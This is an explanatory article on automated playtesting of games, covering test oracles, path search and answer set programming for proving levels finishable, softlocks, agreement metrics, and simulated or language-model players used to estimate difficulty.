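# Automated playtesting and AI judges of AI-made work

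## What does it mean for a program to playtest a game?

Automated playtesting uses computer programs to check a game by running, solving or playing it. Studios have mostly given this job to people. The research goes back about two decades. Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022), in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, collected 166 papers from 2004 to 2021, 37 of them from 2020. Some of this research concerns levels and games that other programs made. Language models can now write whole games as well, so one AI system may make a game and the same system or another may judge it.

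### Playtesting by people

In ordinary playtesting, a person plays an unfinished game to check whether players can complete it, whether it has bugs and whether it is fun. Large studios have quality-assurance teams for this, while smaller ones hire outside testers or have the developers do it.

The sessions take several forms. UC Santa Cruz's *Testing Methods* describes a think-aloud test, in which a player in a lab voices thoughts and feelings while playing and a researcher prompts when necessary. The sessions often continue until nothing new turns up or the time or money runs out. Davis, Steury and Pagulayan, in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game*, treat the consumer playtest as a kind of survey. Bungie, the developer of the shooter *Halo 3*, recorded thousands of hours of play by ordinary players so that its staff could replay the screen, the player's face and the button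 presses together. According to Microsoft's *The process of testing Halo3*, a staff post that retells an article in *Wired*, Bungie also logged where and how quickly players died, to find stretches that were too hard. A public trial version drew more than 800,000 players and 12 million hours of play.

Few developers can call on that many people, and a bigger game needs more of them. The work also starts again whenever the design changes. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), from the publisher Electronic Arts, describes a repeated cycle in which testers play and designers study the data and adjust the game. Even so, all twelve developers who answered a survey by Politowski and colleagues tested by hand, and none used scripts to play. They were also sceptical about automated agents, though twelve people are too few to represent the industry.

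### Programs that make games

Procedural content generation means using algorithms to make game content, such as levels, maps, quests, weapons and even rules. The space-trading game *Elite* (1984) fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a handful of numbers and expanding them when needed. *Minecraft* builds each world from a 64-bit number, which allows about 18 quintillion worlds, and people will only ever explore a tiny fraction of them.

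A generator is a program that makes something, and what it makes is called an artifact. In *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2011) distinguish constructive generators, which make an artifact once and take care not to break it in the process, from generate-and-test generators, which discard any artifact that fails a test and try again. Search-based generation is a special case of generate-and-test in which the test gives each candidate a numerical score and the program replaces the worst candidates with altered copies of the best. The tester is therefore part of the generator and has to score every candidate in every round. One early system, by Hom and Marks, searched a space of 5,616 board games similar to Tic-Tac-Toe, Reversi and Checkers. Playing a single ten-minute match of each would take two people 936 hours.

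Language models have widened the range of what generators can make. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) relays an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of *Saltline*, a browser-based shooter, from one prompt in about eight hours without human feedback.

How much a bad artifact matters depends on whether the player can avoid it. Many of the randomly generated guns in *Borderlands* are useless, and sorting through them is part of the game. But a dungeon that the player must cross has to be passable. Liu, Snodgrass and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation*, compare a generated picture of a car with mismatched wheels, which is still plainly a car, to a level whose final door has no key. The level is essentially worthless until someone repairs it.

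### Four questions and the oracle problem

Someone testing a generated game might want to know whether it runs, whether a player can finish it, whether it is suitably hard and fair, and whether people enjoy it. Each question is harder to answer than the one before it, partly because it is less clear what a right answer would be.

Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, a term that dates from William Howden's work in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400 to tell whether that is correct. For most real programs, nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes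 a lot of effort.

Barr, Harman and colleagues give a formal version in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Let G be the ground truth, a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the oracle the tester has. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every test run a, so everything D accepts is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a) for every a, so D accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both.

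Unsoundness is probably the worse fault in practice, because people tend to stop looking for problems once a test passes. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, gives an example. A multiplication instruction was broken, but one test kept passing because it used the same wrong formula to write to its arrays and to read from them.

Judging whether a game runs takes the least knowledge. Barr and colleagues use the term "implicit oracle" for a check that relies on facts true of nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault. A tester can feed the game random inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and report any that crash it. This won't catch a game that runs smoothly but can't be finished because its exit is walled off.

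To judge whether a player can finish a level, a tester needs a specification, often just a short list of the possible moves and the goal. The question then has a yes-or-no answer, which a program can sometimes prove. But somebody still has to write the specification. If only a player with perfect reflexes could make the last jump, whether the level counts as finishable depends on how the designer specified jumping.

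Difficulty and fairness are matters of degree, and they depend on who is playing. Designers use "balance" to mean how equal the chances of winning are for different players, sides or strategies. Hom and Marks had a program play both sides of each board game and preferred games with a small difference in score, because they assumed that a good game favours neither side. The designers of *The Sims Mobile*, a game about everyday life, wanted its careers to be about equally hard to complete. In both cases someone chose the target. If a level defeats half of all newcomers and one veteran in fifty, whether that is a fault depends on whom the level is for.

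Politowski and colleagues consider enjoyment the main specification of a game, but nobody knows how to write that specification. In 2011, Togelius and colleagues thought that any estimate of how much a piece of content adds to the fun would inevitably rest on conflicting assumptions. Eight years later, Zhao and colleagues still called how to measure fun an open question, and before a game's launch they relied on its designers' opinions as the best approximation they had. The ground truth is what players feel, which researchers can infer only from what players say and do, and players disagree with one another.

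### Inspect it, simulate play, or ask people

Togelius and colleagues sort the ways of scoring generated content into three classes. One class, the direct evaluation function, inspects the artifact without playing it. It extracts features, such as the number of paths to a maze's exit or the firing rate of a weapon, and maps them to a number. The mapping may come from a designer's theory or from data. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, asked players of a *Super Mario Bros* clone about their experience and trained neural networks on the answers. The networks predicted six states, including fun, frustration and boredom, from a level's settings and a player's style. Direct scoring is usually fast, but the features are only proxies for the quality someone cares about, and a maze with many paths to the exit may still be dull.

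A simulation-based evaluation function has an artificial agent play the artifact and computes a score from the play trace, the record of states and actions in that session. In one racing game, a neural network that had learned to drive like a particular person drove each candidate track. The track's score depended on how far the car got, how much its progress varied and how its top speed compared with its average. Togelius and Schmidhuber used an agent that learns during the test. They gave low scores to rule sets that were impossible or trivial and high scores to those the agent could learn after some time. These simulations take enough computation that some searches last days.

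Interactive functions base the score on how real players respond during play. A questionnaire gets explicit answers but interrupts the game. Indirect signs, such as when a player quits or how hard they press the buttons, don't interrupt it but are noisy. A system can also combine classes of function. Browne's Ludi, which invents board games, used both direct measures and simulated matches. Browne based its scoring on a study of existing games and on measurements of which features players preferred.

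### Kinds of tester

A tester is any program that examines an artifact by running, solving or playing it. A playtesting agent is a tester that plays by making moves or giving inputs, as a person would.

The simplest playtesting programs press buttons at random or follow a script. Random play requires few resources and reaches unusual game states, but it rarely gets far in a game that demands skill. A script repeats one route reliably but tends to break when the level's layout changes. Luo and colleagues report that when Electronic Arts tested *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, it kept scripted bots for some jobs and used learned agents for difficult navigation.

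Path search treats a game as a network of states connected by moves. The A* algorithm explores the states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate, called a heuristic, of the cost still to come. It suited *The Sims Mobile* because Zhao and colleagues knew the rules completely and nothing was random. They built their heuristic from career level, experience points and completed career events. They got different styles of play by aiming the search at different target states.

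Monte Carlo tree search needs a copy of the game that it can run forward. From the current state, it simulates many continuations, gives more simulations to the moves that have done well, and then makes the most promising move. Researchers have used it to build personas, which are agents with the goals of one type of player, such as a collector or a speed-runner, by changing what counts as doing well.

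A constraint solver can test a game without playing it. Someone writes the game's rules as logical statements, and the solver searches for a solution that satisfies them or shows that none exists. Smith and Mateas did this for simple games with answer set programming, a form of constraint programming. They could deduce whether a player could win a game, and whether the player could win it without shooting anyone.

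Other agents learn to play. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward, while in imitation learning it copies recorded human play. The reward affects what the agent encounters. An agent rewarded for a high score may keep following the same safe route and never reach much of the game. Gordillo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for novelty, and these agents covered more of a complex 3D scene than earlier techniques had.

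The newest kind is a language-model agent that takes in screenshots and sends back mouse and keyboard input, so it needs no access to the game's code or internal state. It still struggles with real-time timing and small interface elements. Models do better when the game waits for them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Luo and colleagues list a score of 54.82 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.95 with another harness that handles the model's reasoning differently. Such scores therefore measure the model and its harness together.

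An agent that plays a game well may still be a poor tester, because a tester has to both reach faulty behaviour and recognise it as faulty. An agent that walks through a wall and carries on has done only the first. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) describes a framework that separates these two tasks. Agents generate sequences of play, the framework replays them, and an automated oracle checks what happens against design constraints and a scenario graph that the developer supplies.

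A language model can take over the second job too. A judge here is a model that gives a verdict or score on an artifact, whether or not it has played or run it. It may look at code, screenshots, video or a play trace, and it may have a rubric, a written list of criteria that it marks one by one. Judges are attractive where nobody can write a conventional oracle. Mughal and Bilal caution that the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is reached and gives no reason to trust it. The judge may rely on a written specification, on criteria from a person, or only on what the model learned in training. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and in just over half, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. Such an oracle works on software that nobody has specified, but its users have less to cite when someone disputes the result.

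### Measuring agreement

Researchers assess testers and judges by comparing their answers with a ground truth, such as human ratings or a reference set of tests. The measure they use depends on the kind of answer.

Rank correlation compares two orderings. Suppose an agent ranks five levels from easiest to hardest as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and players rank the same levels 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's version squares the difference in rank for each level and adds up the squares, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n levels and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), here 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

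For verdicts such as "playable" or "broken", the obvious measure is the share of cases on which judge and people agree. That share can flatter a judge badly when faults are rare. Take 100 levels, of which people find 10 broken:

| | People: playable | People: broken |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: playable | 88 | 7 |
| Judge: broken | 2 | 3 |

The judge and people agree on 91 of the 100 levels, although the judge misses seven of the ten broken ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The judge accepts 95% of levels and people accept 90%, so two independent raters with those rates would agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of levels. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. A judge that accepted every level would agree with people 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

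Mean absolute error applies when the tester predicts a quantity. Suppose 80%, 60% and 30% of players finish three levels, and the tester predicted 70%, 65% and 45%. Its errors are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is 10 points. It also put the levels in the right order, so its rank correlation is 1. A tester that predicted 50%, 30% and 0% would also have a rank correlation of 1, but its mean absolute error would be 30 points. Because each of those predictions is 30 points too low, a designer with some player data could correct them by adding 30 points to each.

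## How can a program show that a level can be finished?

The most direct way is to list moves that take a player from the start to the goal. Anyone can replay them to check the result without trusting the program. Showing that a level can't be finished is harder, because the program has to rule out everything a player could do. On a small level, path search can either find a route or show that there isn't one.

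### Searching a level with a key

This level has two floors of three squares each:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper floor | Key | Start | Hatch |
| Lower floor | Goal | Locked door | Landing |

The player moves one square left or right at a time and picks up the key by stepping on its square. The player can drop from the hatch to the landing but can't climb back up. The door opens only if the player has the key.

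A search works on states, and a state has to include everything that affects what the player can do next. Here, that means the player's position and whether they have the key, because a player on the landing can walk through the door with the key but can't move at all without it. This gives at most twelve states.

The simplest path search is breadth-first search, which is what A* becomes when every move costs the same and the heuristic is always zero. Each round adds every new state that is one move away from a state the search already has:

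| Round | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start without key |
| 1 | Key square with key; hatch without key |
| 2 | Start with key; landing without key |
| 3 | Hatch with key |
| 4 | Landing with key |
| 5 | Door with key |
| 6 | Goal with key |

The search finds the goal in round 6, by the route left, right, right, drop, left, left. No route is shorter, because the search had already covered everything reachable within five moves.

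In round 2 the player is back on the start square but now has the key, so this is a new state. A search that recorded only squares would discard it as a repeat and stop following the route through the key. It would report that the level can't be finished if it treated the door as shut, or a four-move route (right, drop, left, left) that doesn't work if it treated the door as open.

If the key is removed from the level, the search runs out of new states after finding four. This proves that nobody can finish the level under these rules, since the search has covered every state a player can get into. Such proofs take a lot of computation in bigger levels. Each additional kind of key doubles the number of possible states, so a level with 1,000 squares and ten different keys can have up to 1,024,000.

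### Softlocks and shortcuts

With the key in place, the level can be finished, but a player who drops before fetching the key is stuck on the landing for good. This is a softlock, a state in which the game hasn't ended but the player can no longer reach the goal. A program can find softlocks by also searching backwards from the goal and marking every state from which a player can still get there. The forward search found nine states, and the backward search marks all of them except the landing without the key.

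A ladder from the landing to the hatch would fix this. But suppose the designer wants the level to teach players to fetch the key before they drop. In the original level, every solution requires this because players can't climb back up. With the ladder, a player can drop straight away, find the door locked, climb back, fetch the key and drop again. That solution takes ten moves and needs no planning.

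A tester that looked only at the shortest solution would miss this, because the shortest is still the six-move route that uses the idea. To check that every solution uses the idea, the program has to search for one that doesn't. Here it could record in each state whether the player has ever dropped without the key, then search for a route that reaches the goal after such a drop.

So "can be finished" can mean at least three things. A level is finishable if some route reaches the goal. It is free of softlocks if the goal stays reachable from every state a player can get into. It is free of shortcuts if every solution uses the idea the designer wants to teach. The original level has a softlock, and adding the ladder removes it but creates a shortcut.

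### Building only levels that meet the rules

In the examples so far, a person made the level and a program tested it. A generate-and-test program could use the same tests to discard bad levels that it generates. With answer set programming, a solver can instead build only levels that fit a description, as Smith and Mateas (2011) explain in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*.

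The description has three main kinds of rule. A choice rule lists facts that may be true, a deductive rule derives further facts, and an integrity constraint forbids a combination of facts. In an example from Smith and Mateas, it may have rained and a sprinkler may have been on. Either one makes the grass wet, and otherwise it is dry. This gives four consistent sets of facts, called answer sets: dry, wet from rain, wet from the sprinkler, and wet from both. A constraint that the sprinkler never runs in the rain removes the last set.

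A simple maze generator needs only a few such rules, once the programmer has listed the squares, their neighbours, the start and the goal:

```
{ wall(X) : square(X) }.
:- start(X), wall(X).
reachable(X) :- start(X).
reachable(Y) :- reachable(X), next_to(X,Y), not wall(Y).
:- goal(X), not reachable(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a line that begins with it forbids whatever follows. Any square except the start may be a wall. The start is reachable, and so is any open square next to a reachable one. The last line forbids mazes with an unreachable goal, so every answer set is a finishable maze. For a level with a key, `reachable` would need to track both the square and whether the player has the key.

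Horswill (2021) points out in *Answer Set Programming for PCG* that standard first-order logic can't express concepts like "reachable." In that logic, the two `reachable` rules would also hold if every square counted as reachable, including a goal behind solid walls. Answer set programming accepts a fact only if the rules justify it, so the walled-off goal doesn't count as reachable.

That strictness also makes the programs hard to debug, because adding a rule can create answer sets as well as remove them. Horswill and three doctoral students once spent 20 minutes on a 12-line program that had no answer sets, and they never worked out why. So when a solver used for testing finds no level that meets the description, the mistake may be in the description.

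Generate-and-test completes a maze before testing it. Most answer set solvers instead make one choice at a time and reject a half-built maze as soon as it breaks a rule. For example, in a 10-by-10 maze with a fixed start and goal, once the solver has put walls on all four sides of the start, no choice for the other 94 squares can help. The solver therefore rejects 2⁹⁴ mazes (about 20 billion billion billion) without building any of them, then goes back and changes a recent choice. Many solvers also record the combination of choices that caused the failure and avoid repeating it. Smith and Mateas don't claim that these solvers are always faster, and generate-and-test may do fine if most random levels pass the test.

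### Ruling out bad solutions in Refraction

*Refraction* is an online puzzle game that teaches fractions. Players place pieces on a 10-by-10 grid to guide laser beams from sources to targets that each need a particular fraction of full power. Benders turn a beam, splitters divide it into halves or thirds, and combiners add beams together. *A Case Study of Expressively Constrainable Level Design Automation Tools* (Smith, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) describes tools that could generate a puzzle together with one intended solution, and a separate tool that searched for alternative solutions.

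Players may find an easier solution than the intended one. *Quantifying over Play*, Smith, Butler and Popović's 2013 follow-up, describes a level that a person designed for practising 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. Some students add the denominators as well and think that 1/6 + 1/6 makes 2/12, so the designer included two 1/6 sources as a trap. Much later, the team realised that 1/6 is equal to 2/12, so a player could use just one of the trap sources and do no addition.

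Smith and colleagues wrote the whole task as a single logical problem instead of running the two tools in sequence, with one generating puzzles and the other rejecting those with shortcuts. In sequence, the generator could keep producing variations that all failed for the same reason. If no puzzle met the request, it would have to go through every possible puzzle before it could report that.

Let p be a puzzle, s its intended solution and t any arrangement of pieces that a player might try. A generator of solvable puzzles has to satisfy:

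∃p, s: Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p)

That is, there is a puzzle with an acceptable layout and an arrangement that solves it. A generator of shortcut-free puzzles has to satisfy:

∃p, s ∀t: Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p) ∧ [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)]

The puzzle has a solution, and the added part ensures that every arrangement that solves it uses the required concept.

The "for all t" makes the problem harder. Finding a solvable puzzle is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. Given a puzzle and a solution, it only has to simulate the beams. But to show that a puzzle has no shortcuts, the computer has to rule out every arrangement that could be one. Smith and colleagues show that the general problem is complete for NP^NP, which is roughly the class of problems that an NP-style search could solve if it could get instant answers to NP problems along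 the way. Computer scientists believe that this class is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The result concerns the worst case as puzzles grow, so a particular puzzle may still be quick to find.

In practice, one solver generates a puzzle with its solution, and another searches for a shortcut. Each shortcut becomes a constraint on the first solver, ruling out other puzzles that would fail for the same reason. The designer marks which facts belong to the puzzle rather than the solution, and defines the concept, for example "uses at least six benders".

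On a 2011 laptop, the system took 7 seconds to produce a puzzle in which every solution needs at least one splitter and one combiner, and 19 seconds for two of each. It took 152 seconds to meet a much stricter request for a puzzle with three pairs of sources and targets that players could connect only with a single network that used every piece.

This let designers request a puzzle with no bad solutions, instead of requesting one with a good solution and then hunting for bad ones. It also allowed more open puzzles. A human designer might fill the grid with obstacles to keep the number of solutions small enough to check by hand. In 74 seconds, the program found a single-network puzzle with no obstacles.

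The evidence is a handful of example puzzles, and Smith and colleagues didn't test whether children learned more from them. The concept is also only a proxy for understanding, because a player who shuffles pieces until the targets light up may place six benders without learning anything about fractions.

A simpler approach is to look for puzzles with very few solutions. If there is only one, the designer can inspect it and knows that every player who finishes has found it. Sturtevant, in *Exploring EPCG in The Witness*, did this for a game in which players draw a line through a grid while obeying the symbols on it. In about 16 minutes, one run tried all 82.6 million ways to place six marks that the line must cross on a 4-by-4 board, and kept the puzzles with the fewest solutions. A person still had to pick out the interesting ones. The method suits only small boards, because the number of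 possible lines from corner to corner grows from 8,512 on a 4-by-4 board to more than 1.2 million on a 5-by-5 board.

### Keeping players from getting stuck

Some games barely need a solvability check. Smith and colleagues note that players in *Spelunky* carry bombs and ropes, which get them past almost anything the generator puts in their way. In most platform games, players can't get past obstacles so easily.

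*Sturgeon* (Cooper, 2022) generated levels for seven games, including *Super Mario Bros.* and *The Legend of Zelda*. The system takes patterns of neighbouring tiles from example levels and adds constraints that ensure the player can reach the goal. It treats each location as a point in a network and each possible move as a link with conditions. For example, a jump might need solid ground under the take-off point and open squares along the arc. The solver has to choose tiles so that a route of usable links joins the start to the goal. The route doesn't have to be short, and some are quite roundabout.

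This guarantees one route but doesn't prevent softlocks. *Stuck in the Middle* (Cooper and Bazzaz, 2025) adds constraints that make the solver search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal while it builds the level. Every location the player can reach must either lead to the goal or be a "sink", a place such as a pit where the player is bound to lose. Without the exception for sinks, pits would count as softlocks and the solver would never include them.

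A sink could also repair the two-floor level. Instead of a ladder, the designer could add a guard who catches anyone who lands without the key. The player would lose and start again, so there would be no softlock, and every solution would still involve fetching the key before the drop.

Cooper and Bazzaz generated 50 levels with each set-up. Preventing softlocks raised the median generation time from 0.17 to 0.53 seconds in a digging game, from 0.18 to 1.38 seconds in an ice-sliding game and from 1.59 to 7.36 seconds in a version of *Super Mario Bros.* They describe the slowdown as roughly three to five times, although the ice game's median rose nearly eightfold. A few extra seconds matter little when a studio makes the level before release. The system could also repair a level in which players got trapped between two pipes, by adding one block to jump from.

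Both systems track only the player's position, which isn't enough for the two-floor level. The landing is on the way to the goal, so a check of positions alone that treated the door as open would find nothing wrong with the level. Cooper and Bazzaz leave inventories and power-ups to future work. One option is to give the solver two copies of the map, one for a player without the key and one for a player with it, and make the key square lead from the first to the second. This amounts to searching over position and key together, so each new key also doubles the map.

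### The model and the game

These guarantees apply to a model of the rules, which may differ from the game people play. For the platformer *Super Cat Tales*, Cooper used a simplified model of movement that ignores velocity and the differences between the cats. If a jump in the real game needs a run-up, the model may allow it even where players can't make it.

Which errors in the model matter depends on the claim. A level that the solver marks as finishable may be impossible if the model allows a move that the game doesn't. A puzzle that it marks as shortcut-free may have a shortcut if the model lacks a move that the game allows, such as a glitch that lets players slip through a wall. Either error can make a softlock check wrong, because an extra move in the model may provide an escape that players don't have, and a missing move may lead to a place where they get stuck. Replaying a route in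 the finished game will show whether it works, but replay can't confirm that no shortcut exists.

A program can also test the level while the game is running. For *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game*, Kar (2026) built *Momentum*, a game that generates its track as the player runs, so there is no finished level to check beforehand. Two agents travel ahead of the player. One flies above the track, scanning for a gap wide enough to run through, and can delete obstacles that block the way. Because it checks one row at a time, the scan alone would accept a gap on the left followed half a metre later by a gap on the right, so a further check looks for solid objects anywhere in the corridor. The other agent runs along the ground, using a map of walkable surfaces that the game engine keeps rebuilding.

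That map is a model, and it can be wrong. The ground agent sometimes got stuck at the seams between sections of track, even where the way looked clear. When this happened, Kar's program moved the agent forward so it could continue. Kar calculates from the code that the flying agent needs at most 924 rays to scan each ten metres of track. But Kar reports no measurements from runs, so nobody knows yet whether the agents reduce the number of blocked sections players meet.

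*Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EndWeaver, a system that tests quests with several endings. A smoke test is a quick check that new content works at all, and here it has to reach every ending. EndWeaver gives a language model the quest description and information about the game's design. The model lists different ways to complete the quest, such as making an onion and tomato salad or a lettuce and tomato salad in a cooking game. It then breaks each one into small tasks and writes code that turns the tasks into game inputs. As the game runs, EndWeaver records the states and actions in a graph, merges repeated states and removes detours.

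With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, EndWeaver reached all three endings in each of four games. In the cooking game, *Overcooked Plus*, 30% of its successful runs reached the hardest ending, compared with 2% for an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The PPO agent mostly reached the easiest ending. EndWeaver needed about 15,000 game steps in that game and PPO needed 2.9 million, but this comparison leaves out the computing needed to run the language model. EndWeaver did less well in a real-time strategy game based on *StarCraft II*, where it planned in advance but the situation kept changing. Only 6% of its successful runs in that game reached the hardest ending, slightly fewer than with PPO.

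When EndWeaver reaches an ending, it does so in the game itself, which is better evidence that the ending can be reached than a route through a simplified model. But EndWeaver can't show that an ending is impossible to reach.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no route proves that a level can't be finished only if it has covered every reachable state. The search of the level without a key was conclusive because it had run out of new states. If the search of the two-floor level had been stopped after five rounds, it would have found no route, although there is one with six moves.

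Cooper and Bazzaz had to deal with this because their solver searches a fixed number of steps. They require the last two steps to give the same result, which shows that another step would add nothing. The limit was 25 steps for the *Mario* levels they generated, but they had to raise it to 30 to analyse an existing one. Without the check, too low a limit could have left out places that players can reach, and any softlocks there.

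Agents that play the game usually have no such check. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku, EndWeaver still completed every quest in *Overcooked Plus* but never reached the hardest ending. A tester who had only those models might have reported that ending as broken. Without the planning step that lists different ways to complete a quest, even the stronger models found only the easiest ending.

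### Routes that no person could play

Players may be unable to follow a route even if it is correct and the model is accurate. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. A solver that chooses an input for every frame can rely on a jump that works in only one frame, and the level would still count as finishable. The two-floor level can't have this problem, because the player can wait as long as they like between moves.

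A designer can require a margin for error, such as a route that still works when each input comes a few frames early or late. The solver can then prove that the level allows that margin. It can't determine how much margin people need, which is a question of difficulty.

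## Can simulated players tell how hard and how fair a game is?

Simulated players can often predict which of two levels people will find harder. They are worse at predicting how many people will pass a level, unless someone corrects their predictions with results from real players. They can also measure how often each side wins a competitive game, but those win rates hold only for players like the simulated ones.

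### Why a strong agent misleads

Researchers usually measure a level's difficulty by its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The obvious test is to have an agent play each level many times and record its pass rate. Suppose a strong agent does this for five levels, which people then play too:

| Level | People's pass rate | Agent's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% |
| B | 75% | 99% |
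| C | 60% | 97% |
| D | 40% | 94% |
| E | 20% | 88% |

The agent puts the levels in the right order of difficulty, so its rank correlation with people is 1. But its pass rates are all too high, by an average of 39 percentage points. A designer who took them literally would think level E was easy, although people fail it four times out of five.

Subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct these results, because the gap between the agent's and people's pass rates grows from 10 points on level A to 68 on level E. A designer who knew people's pass rates for A and E could fit a straight line through those two levels to estimate the others. The estimates would be 84% for B, 73% for C and 55% for D, which are still 9 to 15 points too high. The line also magnifies chance variation in the agent's results. Those results span only 12 points while people's span 70, so a one-point change in the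 agent's pass rate moves the estimate by nearly six.

A strong agent may even get the order of difficulty wrong, because different things can be hard for it than for people. For an agent with perfect timing, a jump that most people miss is no harder than walking.

Researchers have tried three remedies: training the agent to copy human moves, handicapping it, and using data from real players to estimate human results from the agent's.

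### Copying human moves

In *Candy Crush Saga*, a puzzle game from King, players swap neighbouring sweets to line up three or more of a kind. Liu and colleagues report that Gudmundsson and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on records of people playing this game and its sequel, *Candy Crush Soda Saga*. The network predicted which move a person would most likely make, including on levels not in its training data.

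Slides from King by Asadi (2019) show how this becomes a difficulty test. The network takes in the board and gives a probability for each of the 144 possible swaps of two neighbours on a 9-by-9 board. An agent uses the network to play every level, and King compares the agent's success rate with the players'.

Such an agent doesn't need to play well, since it learns people's bad habits along with their good ones. But it can still make fewer mistakes than they do. If 60% of players find the best move on some board and the other 40% make various errors, an agent that always plays the most likely move will make no errors there. An agent that picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities will make errors as often as people do.

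A single network also averages over different kinds of player. For a thesis supervised at King, Anghileri (2018) trained agents on separate groups of *Candy Crush* players so that the agents would play with different strategies.

The main drawback is that the method needs data from human players. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, point out that when a game introduces a new type of puzzle, there are no human moves to copy, so nothing determines how the agent will behave. A studio that hasn't released its game has the same problem with every level. King has thousands of levels and many players, so the method suits it unusually well. According to an undated report by WN Hub, King still wants its testing bot to play like people rather than outperform them. The bot can now also adjust levels that miss the designers' criteria, and the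 designers review the best versions of those levels.

### Handicaps and personas

An agent that has learned to win can be made to play worse. Liu and colleagues describe a *Mario* agent by Guzdial and colleagues whose controls are deliberately imprecise, so its actions sometimes go wrong. Other researchers have limited the computation available to Monte Carlo tree search to imitate less skilled players. The handicap has to resemble whatever limits human players. Imprecise controls, for example, make a narrow jump harder but do little to make a puzzle confusing. Choosing how large to make the handicap is also hard without results from human players.

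Personas change an agent's goals rather than its skill. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) built four personas for *MiniDungeons 2*, a turn-based game in which a hero crosses a dungeon of monsters, treasure and potions to reach an exit. Each persona scores a position with its own formula. The Monster Killer's score is 0.7 times the share of monsters killed plus 0.3 times the hero's closeness to the exit, minus 5 if the hero is dead. The Treasure Collector's formula counts treasure instead of monsters. The Runner's rewards reaching the exit in few steps, and the Completionist's rewards killing or collecting everything.

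With standard tree search, these personas reached the exit in only 9% to 13% of runs. Holmgård and colleagues therefore replaced the rule that decides which moves to explore further. They bred new rules over 100 generations, keeping those that best served each persona's goal on six maps. Then they ran each persona 50 times on each of 11 maps:

| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasure collected | Reached the exit |
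|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| Monster Killer | 67% | 7% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | 35% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 100% |

The goals clearly changed how the agents played, but the Completionist collected no more treasure than the Runner. The Completionist's evolved search rule contained a term that counted against opening treasure chests. A designer who trusted the persona's name would misjudge how thorough players behave.

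The last column doesn't measure difficulty either. The Treasure Collector's failures were runs that hit a 300-second time limit, often because the agent kept roaming the map. On one map, it and the Monster Killer never reached the exit, while the other two agents always did.

The personas are more useful for showing what a map allows. On another map, all four reached the exit every time, collected the one treasure on the way and drank no potions. A designer who wanted to offer a choice of routes could see that this map gave players little reason to take different ones. No people took part in these experiments, so they don't show whether real treasure hunters would play like the Treasure Collector.

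An agent can also seem human without playing at human strength. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people chose the most human-like of three types of computer-controlled team. Nine chose the type that combined a language model with reinforcement learning, five chose reinforcement learning alone, and one chose scripted agents. But the reinforcement-learning team won 1% of its games against people, while the scripted team won 13%. On average, none of the three scored above neutral for human-likeness.

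### Converting an agent's results into human ones

Roohi and colleagues had data from 95,266 people who played the first 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a puzzle game in which players pop groups of coloured bubbles within a limited number of moves. They calculated each player's pass rate on a level as one divided by the number of attempts, so passing on the fourth attempt gave a rate of 25%. They then trained a new reinforcement-learning agent for each level, which took about 60 hours per level.

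The agent's own pass rate was a poor guide to the human pass rate, especially on later levels, which it rarely passed with the number of moves that people get. If an agent fails two levels every time, its pass rate can't show which is harder, even if it nearly finishes one and gets nowhere on the other. Roohi and colleagues therefore used 16 statistics from its play, such as the share of goals it completed and the number of moves it had left. They fitted a linear formula to predict the human pass rate from these statistics and tested it on levels they had left out of the fitting. The mean absolute error was 11 percentage points.

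In a follow-up, *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (2021), Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues tried to improve the estimates for hard levels by adding tree search, with the trained agent suggesting moves. On the five hardest levels, the original agent had passed at most 0.6% of the time, while the combined agent passed between 15% and 60% of the time. This wider range made the levels easier to tell apart.

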